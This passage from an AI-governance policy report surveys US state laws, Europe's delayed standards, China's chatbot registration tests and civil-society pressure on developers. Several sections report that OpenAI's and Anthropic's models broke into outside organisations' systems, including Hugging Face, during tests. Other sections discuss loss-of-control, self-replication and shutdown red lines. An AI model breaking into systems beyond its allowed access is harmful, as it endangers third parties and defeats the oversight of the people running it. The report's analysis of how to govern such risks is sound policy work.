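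The auditors ask for a statement of applicability, in which the company records whether it applies each of the 38 controls listed in an annex to the standard, and why. One control is a process for staff to report concerns. Larkspur might write that it applies this control through an anonymous channel, and attach the procedure. An auditor could then ask for the log of concerns and evidence of how managers responded. Larkspur may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

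### Texas, Colorado and other states

Texas passed its law in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It bans a short list of practices, most of them only when intentional, such as deliberately developing an AI system to encourage suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce these bans. A company has 60 days to cure a violation and faces a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for one it cannot cure.

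The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* protects a defendant that discovers a violation in one of four ways: through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. The condition about following NIST applies only to the internal review. Even a company that follows the NIST profile faithfully isn't protected by this clause if it never notices its violation. Lawyers often describe the law more broadly, as a general safe harbour for companies that follow NIST. DLA Piper (2025) and Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, both read it this way.

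The clause matters even less to frontier developers, because the bans don't cover a model that helps with a weapon by accident, and the attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) went further, though the state later retreated from it. The act covered AI systems that help to make important decisions about people, such as those on loans or jobs. Businesses using these systems had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Developers and users also had a defence if they discovered and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the standards. The defence listed NIST "and" ISO, so a company had to follow both unless it followed an equivalent framework.

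Legislators moved the act's start from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on changes (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027, though *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) mentions that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. Probably no company ever used the defence.

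The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO. Developers must still tell business customers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limits, and keep records for three years. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the rewrite removed the duty of care and the risk management programmes. Companies have less need of a safe harbour when the law requires less of them, so its removal was a natural consequence.

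| Law | Standard named | Effect of following it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | Protection if an internal review finds the violation | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | A defence if the company also finds and cures the violation | Replacement due |
| Colorado, 2026 | None | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |
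| Montana, 2025 | NIST's framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework | Helps to meet a duty; no separate reward | In the state code |
| California, SB 53 | None by name | None; large developers describe how they use standards | In force |

Montana's law requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system to write a risk policy after deploying the system, and to consider the standards when writing it. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) refers to "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a mistake for 42001.

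Fryc also lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability suits if they test their systems in line with industry best practice and send the results to the state. This would help developers far more than the Texas clause, which protects a company only from the attorney general. Injured people would also lose more if the standard turned out to be weak.

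### Europe's late standards

The EU relied on standards that nobody had written yet. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, and the data behind it must be "sufficiently representative". The Act doesn't explain how to measure this. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to provide such details by April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026.

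The committees missed the deadline. They work by consensus, their experts mostly have other jobs, and they had to turn the protection of fundamental rights into instructions for engineers. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it covers the organisation while the Act covers the product. A 42001 certificate therefore creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Companies could still have complied without the harmonised standards, though with more work and less certainty. Without them, makers of some biometric systems could not assess their own products and needed an outside body to do it.

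In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules when standards and other support became available, and by two set dates at the latest. EU negotiators agreed on a delay in May 2026, and the resulting amendments, the AI Omnibus, made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). These are delays of sixteen and twelve months. Developers of general-purpose models got no delay, since their code of practice was already available.

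Late standards were one of several causes of the delay. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. Dozens of company heads had also lobbied for a pause. But the missing standards gave supporters of a delay a respectable argument, because it seems unfair to fine a company for not meeting standards that do not exist yet.

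This sets a poor precedent, because companies whose employees help write the standards gain time if the writing goes slowly, whether or not anyone intends it. The Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" when standards are late, but legislators chose to postpone the rules instead. The postponement may also have had an effect outside Europe. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) counts the EU agreement among the signs of concern about overregulation that came before Colorado rewrote its law.

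### Contracts and lawsuits

A customer can make a standard binding by putting it in a contract. Faveri and colleagues place government procurement under the "power of the purse", in contrast to the "power of the pen" that legislators use. Private buyers have the same power. Microsoft, for example, asks for ISO/IEC 42001 certification from certain suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses. A supplier without the certificate may lose the business, even though it breaks no law.

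Requiring standards through contracts works best when the buyer is much larger than the seller. Microsoft can insist on a certificate from a small software firm, but a small firm that buys access to a frontier model usually has to accept the developer's terms. Governments are among the few customers large enough to demand more from frontier developers. Contracts are also often confidential, so outsiders may never learn that a developer broke one, and normally only the parties can enforce them.

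Courts can use standards too. Fryc argues that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements" because judges look to industry standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. That is plausible, but the two rulings Fryc quotes on the point involved a school district and a cruise line. In one, the court said that advisory guidelines are admissible evidence but "not conclusive".

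### Paperwork or safety

Critics of certification say that it checks a company's paperwork and not the safety of its models. Koch similarly warns that a company can satisfy a management standard while its agents lack controls at run time. Anthropic's experience supports this criticism. It announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and in 2026 its models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. The auditors may not have made any mistake, since they examined how the company managed its AI work, but a customer who took the certificate as proof that Anthropic's tests were secure would have been wrong.

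Defenders can reply that bad management causes accidents. For instance, an auditor who asked OpenAI for a log of concerns might have found the staff's security warnings before the Hugging Face breach, if staff had reported them through the official channel and the company had shown the auditor everything.

Both points are sound, and together they suggest that a contract can reasonably require a certificate, but that having one is a poor defense against liability. Some courts have taken a similar view of older industries. Fryc cites a Tennessee case against DaimlerChrysler to show that a company that follows industry standards can still face punitive damages if it knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it.

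### Who sits on the committees

The other common criticism is that large companies dominate the committees. Johnson and Bowman worry about the fees that some standards bodies charge, but staff time is probably a bigger cost, since a standard can take years of meetings. Few campaign groups could spare even one person for this work. Microsoft employs a national standards officer and a director of standards for governance, risk and compliance. Both advised Faveri and colleagues on their study, which Google's charitable arm funded.

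Standards bodies answer that companies employ most of the people who understand the systems, and that national institutes, not companies, cast the votes. The EU also pays for consumer groups and trade unions to take part, though they can't vote. Their participation helps, but a delegate who attends every meeting and drafts the text has more influence than one who comments at the end.

It is harder to show that company influence explains what the standards contain. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework both let a company set its own risk criteria, which suits companies, but NIST is a public agency that charges no fee and invites public comment on its drafts. NIST answers to the White House instead, which is how a political instruction about diversity and climate change shaped the revision of its technical framework.

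## China: from ethical norms to registration

In China, a company must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before opening it to the public, and a state committee's standard sets the test for registration. In most other countries, a company can ignore a technical standard until a law, a contract or a court gives it force. China still has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. It controls developers through a series of narrower regulations, which followed a set of ethical norms that carried no penalties.

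### Ethical norms and four sets of rules

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI plan that promised an initial system of laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025, according to MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. A state committee on AI governance issued the norms in September 2021. They come under six headings: human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, responsibility and ethical literacy. ActuIA, a French AI magazine, mentions 18 further norms for specific activities. One of the basic norms is that people should be able to stop interacting with an AI system, or halt it, whenever they choose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the document as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) and notes in its introduction that the norms specify no method of enforcement or punishment.

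The binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, acting with other ministries.

| In force since | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File the algorithm with the regulator; let users switch off personal recommendations |
| January 2023 | Synthetic content, such as face swaps and cloned voices | Check users' identities; label content that could mislead people |
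| August 2023 | Generative AI | Use lawful training data; prevent banned output; pass an assessment and file before a public launch |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata |

Seven departments jointly issued the generative AI rules (Conventus Law, 2023). The signatories of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* include the police ministry and the planning agency. The final text is softer than the first draft of April 2023, which required generated content to be true and accurate. No language model could guarantee that, and the final version calls for effective measures to make content more accurate. It also exempts research, as well as products that companies do not offer to the public in mainland China.

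The ethical norms are becoming binding rules more slowly. Draft measures summarised in Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* would require ethics reviews of AI work that puts health, dignity or public order at risk. In August 2026 a vice minister of industry said several cities were being organised to carry out such reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

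### What a developer files before launch

Services must register if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase from older internet rules that covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, set out the tests in a document published in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* contains an English translation. Under the requirements as translated there, a launch goes roughly as follows.

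1. The developer checks its training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items and have to find at least 96% of them acceptable. If more than 5% of the material from one source is illegal or harmful, the developer should not use that source.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000.
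3. It tests refusals in both directions. Out of 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, it has to refuse at least 285. Out of 300 that it ought to answer, it may refuse no more than 15. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether.
4. The company sends its provincial internet office the assessment, the user agreement, the rules for staff who label data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
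5. Officials put questions of their own to the model. The provincial office passes the file to the national regulator, which decides.
6. The company also files its algorithm in an online registry, explaining what the algorithm does, what data it uses and how the company controls its risks.
7. After the launch, the company labels content and handles complaints. If it discovers illegal output, it has to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

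A company that builds an app on another company's registered model goes through a lighter procedure with the provincial office. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot was one of the first services to open under the rules, at the end of August 2023. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration.

The test standard became a national standard in November 2025, but of the "recommended" type, so it is formally optional, like NIST's framework in the United States. Developers need the registration, though, and officials judge applications largely by the standard, so few companies can treat it as optional. Conventus Law, in *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, described an early draft as helping to implement the 2023 rules. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the rules supply the obligation and the standard supplies the precision, much as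 the AI Act and its code of practice do in Europe. But a Chinese developer has to satisfy the regulator before launching its model, while a European developer can decline to sign the code, launch, and argue about compliance afterwards.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* mostly uses "safety", although the Chinese drafters' own English title uses "security". The standard's first group of risks covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system and damaging the national image. Discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of personal rights come after it. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise find that the generative AI rules focus particularly on the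 safety and security of information content.

The standard contains much less on the dangers that dominate Western safety frameworks. The 2024 version tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for these abilities. A developer could therefore complete all seven steps without learning how much its model would help someone plan a biological attack.

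Registration also comes too late for some risks. It is required only when a company offers a public service in mainland China, so the rules do not cover a model that is used only internally or is still being tested. If a Chinese company's unreleased prototype had broken into Hugging Face during a test, as OpenAI's did, the registration requirement would not have applied. A similar problem arises when developers publish a model's weights for download abroad, as several leading Chinese developers do.

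### Commitments and frameworks

Alongside the regulations, Chinese companies have made promises similar to the Western ones. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at a research institute of the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and research frontier safety. The list resembles the 2023 White House pledge. Unlike the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed, it includes no promise to set thresholds at which companies would stop.

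The government's own non-binding text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in 2024, the second in 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. It wrote the third under the internet regulator's guidance, with help from two of the regulator's institutes and from companies and universities, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those within the technology, those from its use and those that follow for society. It lists technical and managerial responses, with separate guidance for AI developers, deployers, operators and users. The longest of its three appendices is about AI agents. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. "Preventing loss of control" is one of the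 framework's five principles, although TC260 also calls innovation the first priority. The framework is guidance and carries no fines, but TC260 also writes the registration tests and could turn a paragraph of the framework into a test question without a new law.

### What companies have done

Companies have strong reasons to register, because an unregistered service risks suspension. Providers of AI tools must also put a visible notice on generated videos and identify themselves in the metadata, and platforms must check uploaded files for that metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the stricter enforcement of 2026 to these labelling requirements. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that regulators sanctioned several apps, including Jianying and Jimeng AI. Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so enforcement was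 not limited to small firms.

There is much less evidence on the voluntary promises. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments appears on METR's list of companies with a published safety framework. The alliance's commitments lack deadlines and measurable targets, so it is hard to show that a company has broken them. DeepSeek did publish safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing it, which shows some openness but not how thoroughly the company tested R1 before release. In July 2025, two non-signatories, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, published the nearest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework.

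Officials acknowledge gaps in the binding rules too. Wang Zhiwei, who works at one of the internet regulator's institutes, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' own guardrails. A colleague at another institute described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had started building a safety benchmark for models in July, but the concerns it mentions are data leaks and invented answers.

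Courts may also put pressure on developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer owes. If judges follow the commentary, an injured person could cite the framework's guidance on agents as a measure of that care.

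### The announcements of November 2026

On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026) quotes Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, who promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI, regular reviews to remove outdated rules, transition periods and regulatory sandboxes. Developers are to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Voluntary rules will remain, as industry bodies are to produce more self-discipline pacts.

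The justice minister had already spoken in March of faster research on AI legislation, and in July the planning agency promised to speed up an AI Law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Wang gave no date for a draft law. The life-cycle standards could matter more to developers, because they would extend control back to training and internal testing, which the generative AI rules don't cover.

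Wang also told reporters that AI safety incidents around the world in 2026 had shown that no company or country could solve the problem alone, and called for joint work on standards and warnings, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing wants red lines and AI that always remains under human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment and each state to have the right to choose its own form of governance.

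*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post warns that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and notes that the essay does not call for slowing down. Caution about its meaning seems right, since Beijing could believe the danger is real and still distrust a rival that proposes a pause. Only weeks earlier, the columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, described Beijing as dismissing some Western warnings as "fearmongering" and suspecting that calls to slow AI were meant to hold China back.

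### The official case and its critics

Chinese officials present their approach as a middle way. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong (2026) argues that the EU's strict regulation hinders innovation, while the United States leaves too much to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong cites the Hugging Face intrusion as proof of the second point and asks the world's leading AI companies to add the necessary guardrails to their models.

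The intrusion is weaker evidence than Zhong suggests, because China's registration rules would not have covered that test either. The argument that China regulates faster is stronger. In Europe, legislators, independent experts and standards bodies each wrote part of the rules, and late standards helped delay the duties for high-risk AI systems by more than a year. In China, the internet regulator leads the drafting of the rules, guides the committee that writes the tests, and grants registration. It published the labelling rules and their mandatory technical standard on the same day in March 2025, and companies had less than six months to comply.

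Critics object to that same concentration of power. Nobody independent of the regulator checks whether its tests measure danger or merely political embarrassment, and a developer that fails is unlikely to overturn the decision in court. MERICS titled its report on Chinese AI ethics *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Incentives*. The 2021 norms promise privacy and human autonomy, but the state that issued them is also a major user of AI for surveillance and censorship, and the norms give citizens no way to hold the state to those promises.

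Content control probably also takes effort away from other risks, because a company's safety staff will work first on answers that could put its registration at risk. But it has also given China officials who routinely test models before public release and can keep a product off the market, which most Western governments lack. These officials could add a test for biological weapons risks to the requirements fairly quickly, though so far the requirements cover political speech in far more detail.

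## Norms from civil society: declarations, red lines and public pressure

Campaigners, academics and charities cannot keep a chatbot off the market, as China's internet regulator can, and they have no right to see a developer's test results. They therefore try to constrain developers indirectly, by drafting norms for others to adopt, demanding bans from governments, publicly shaming companies, and bringing company leaders together to agree on principles. Some of their ideas have reached later codes and laws, usually in a weaker form or with the duty assigned to someone else.

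### Drafts for others to adopt

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later began grading AI companies on safety, gathered researchers and technology executives at Asilomar in California. They worked through a long list of draft principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. Signatories included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

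Most of the Asilomar principles are as broad as the OECD's, but the twenty-second is more specific. It calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could quickly make them more capable or more numerous. California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in 2018, in a resolution that placed no duties on developers. The White House pledge and the Hiroshima code, both from 2023, listed self-copying as a danger that companies should look for. A limit on self-improvement is still only a proposal, made by the experts who advised Governor Newsom in November 2026. Nobody can show that these later drafters worked from the Asilomar text, since researchers had worried about self-improving machines for decades before 2017.

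The Toronto Declaration of May 2018 drew on existing human rights law to address discrimination by machine learning systems. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, led the drafting. They asked companies to look for discriminatory results, prevent or reduce them, and publish what they had done. If the risk was too high or impossible to reduce, the company should not deploy the system. The similar promise made in Seoul six years later concerned a different harm.

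While legislators negotiated the AI Act, European campaign groups lobbied for a legal duty to check a system's effect on people's rights. Article 27 now requires certain organisations to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they use a high-risk system. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to do an assessment, and neither does the developer that sold it the software, although another article requires the developer to manage risks to fundamental rights. Article 27 is one of the delayed high-risk rules, so it will not apply before December 2027.

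The Partnership on AI is closer to the industry. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and charities and universities joined later. In October 2023 it published *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, an online tool. A developer picks one of three types of model and one of four types of release, and gets a list of minimum practices and additional ones. For example, under this guidance a company that plans to publish the weights of a music generator should have rules on when not to release a model. It should also publish a "key ingredient list", which might give the model's architecture, its size and the computing power used to train it, and pay its data labelers more than their local living wage.

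The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record much the same information as the ingredient list, but they show the record to regulators, and the public gets only a summary of the training data. The pledges, codes and state laws for frontier developers, including those from Hiroshima and Illinois, contain no rule on data workers' pay. Regulators can use the ingredient list, but better pay would cost companies money without reducing the dangers that those texts are meant to prevent.

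### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. Their examples of possible red lines cover both how people use AI and what AI systems can do.

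| Possible line | What it would forbid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Letting AI launch them or take critical command decisions | Which decisions short of a launch are critical |
| Surveillance | Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | How much surveillance is "mass" |
| Impersonation | Systems that pass as human without disclosing that they are AI | How prominent the disclosure must be |
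| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that facilitate their development | How much help is too much |
| Self-replication | Systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Whether the developer's own approval is enough |
| Termination | Developing systems that people cannot stop at once if they lose control | How to prove this in advance |

The organisers don't endorse any particular line, and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This helped them collect more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, and 90 organisations, but it also means that the call contains no rule a developer could break. The line on weapons of mass destruction has the same problem as the OECD and Hiroshima texts, because a chemistry tutor also helps a little with making such weapons. The line on self-replication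 may be easier to satisfy than it looks, because a laboratory that instructs its model to build a better successor has presumably authorised the work.

The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, so the call has support inside the companies it would restrict. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, also signed. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as a company, although it had not kept the promise it made in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

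Governments have mostly talked. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months of the launch. They say the same six dangers came up every time, including help with weapons, loss of control and harm to children. But they report no decision by any government to open negotiations. The most relevant intergovernmental statement, in which the United States and China agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, came in 2024, before the campaign began. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails at a summit in 2026.

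By early December 2026 governments had not reached the kind of agreement the call demands, and the deadline will almost certainly pass without one. Despite their headline demand, the organisers hoped only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing countries to start them, by the end of 2026. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is now aiming for a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

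The organisers cite earlier treaties, including the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, to show that a treaty is possible. The chemical weapons treaty is a good precedent for enforcement, since inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. But the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. AI models are more like biological weapons in this respect, because a laboratory can hide or copy a model much more easily than a warehouse of shells. The organisers recognise this problem and want an independent body to audit compliance, but that body would need a reliable way to measure what a model can do.

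### A public attack on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which targets that company alone. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

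*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. Five days later, more than 1,000 had signed. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also found open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, among the signatories. These groups have little in common besides their criticism of Anthropic. An accelerationist may dislike the rules Anthropic lobbies for, while a safety researcher is more likely to fear its models. That may be why the statement makes no specific demands. Even if Anthropic restored its promise to pause, it might not know whether it had satisfied the signatories.

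The center's role in the statement is a little unclear. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center wrote that it had "joined" a coalition, but its newsletter describes the statement as led by the center (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is listed on the red lines call as an adviser to xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, signed the statement. These facts are worth knowing, though they don't make the charges false.

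Anthropic did weaken its pledges in February, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", since it published a long explanation. The lobbying charge is harder to settle. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the center accuses it of working to weaken other safety bills. In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as explaining that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was unconvinced and considered it a bad sign that Anthropic would open negotiations with such a weak text.

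Anthropic usually answers such criticism by saying that it sets an example. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Two months earlier, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

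The first argument has some merit, since other developers did follow Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks. But they could also follow Anthropic if it weakens its framework.

The statement did not stop investors from buying shares. Hiscott and Hendrycks themselves note that the share sale was the largest ever and raised more than $81 billion. The company's market value later fell from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion, but nothing connects the fall to the statement. The statement probably hurts Anthropic most among the people it wants to hire. Nolan reports that many of the company's first employees came from the AI safety community, some of whose prominent figures have now turned against the company.

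Shaming works best on a company that claims to be virtuous. xAI and Mistral get worse safety grades than Anthropic, but critics can't easily accuse them of betraying a reputation for caution. If campaigners mostly attack the developer that promised most, others may conclude that it is safer to promise little. The campaigners' best reply is that a safety reputation is valuable, so someone has to check whether a company still deserves it.

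### Pressure from employees

Employees have more leverage than most outsiders, because developers compete hard to hire them and they know what happens inside the companies. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits. The red lines organisers cite both events as signs of progress.

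On 28 July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Appealing to the government was more realistic than appealing to their employers, since no developer wants to slow down alone.

The idea then developed quickly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Cimino wrote in October that its ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language, which is partly why the leaked bill did not contain them. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule is fairly precise, but Congress has not adopted it.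 It is unclear how much the letter contributed to these proposals, because the July intrusions had given executives reasons of their own to slow down.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles has no power over AI developers either, but their leaders accepted his invitation to Dumfries House, a stately home in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks on a text. It published the resulting five-page document, which contains ten principles, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the principles, and Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) adds some details from the document.

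1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve human beings and the environment.
4. Power carries responsibility. No person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are "ultimate". Decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom stay with a person.
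6. The principles also cover the physical world, including robots and self-driving cars.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens fairly, including the use of energy, water and land.
9. AI should create more fulfilling work, and entry-level jobs need protection.
10. AI should widen access to education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

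Accounts differ on whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but says it is unclear whether the principles bind them. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation says those five companies and Amazon sent "participants" who contributed to the text. It does not name Meta or xAI. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, told the foundation that "we welcome" the principles.

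A company that has welcomed a text without signing it has made no promise that a regulator or court could enforce. Even a signature would achieve little here, because the foundation explicitly did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system and, as Thesis9 points out, no body checks whether companies follow the principles.

The fifth principle is the most useful because it gives examples of decisions that must stay with a person. A hospital that let software refuse treatment without a doctor's decision would clearly breach it. But the principle mainly restricts organisations that use AI. The guidance is "prudence" for a developer deciding whether to release a model that helps novices make a biological weapon. Hassabis saw the initiative's breadth as a strength. He valued it because "it looks beyond regulation" to questions about how people want to live, according to The Straits Times' *King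 Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

The text's best chance of influence is probably through the British government, which takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027. The G20 has borrowed wording from the OECD before. Burnham attended the launch, and a text that the big American developers have already accepted would be a convenient starting point for his negotiations, though the negotiations might go no further than that text.

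### Ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company helps to write or endorses principles mainly to look responsible and delay binding rules. The Dumfries House process is open to this charge because the companies negotiated in private, gained a royal reception and gave up nothing measurable. Hassabis had already signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, and in 2025 his company loosened the wording of its own safety framework.

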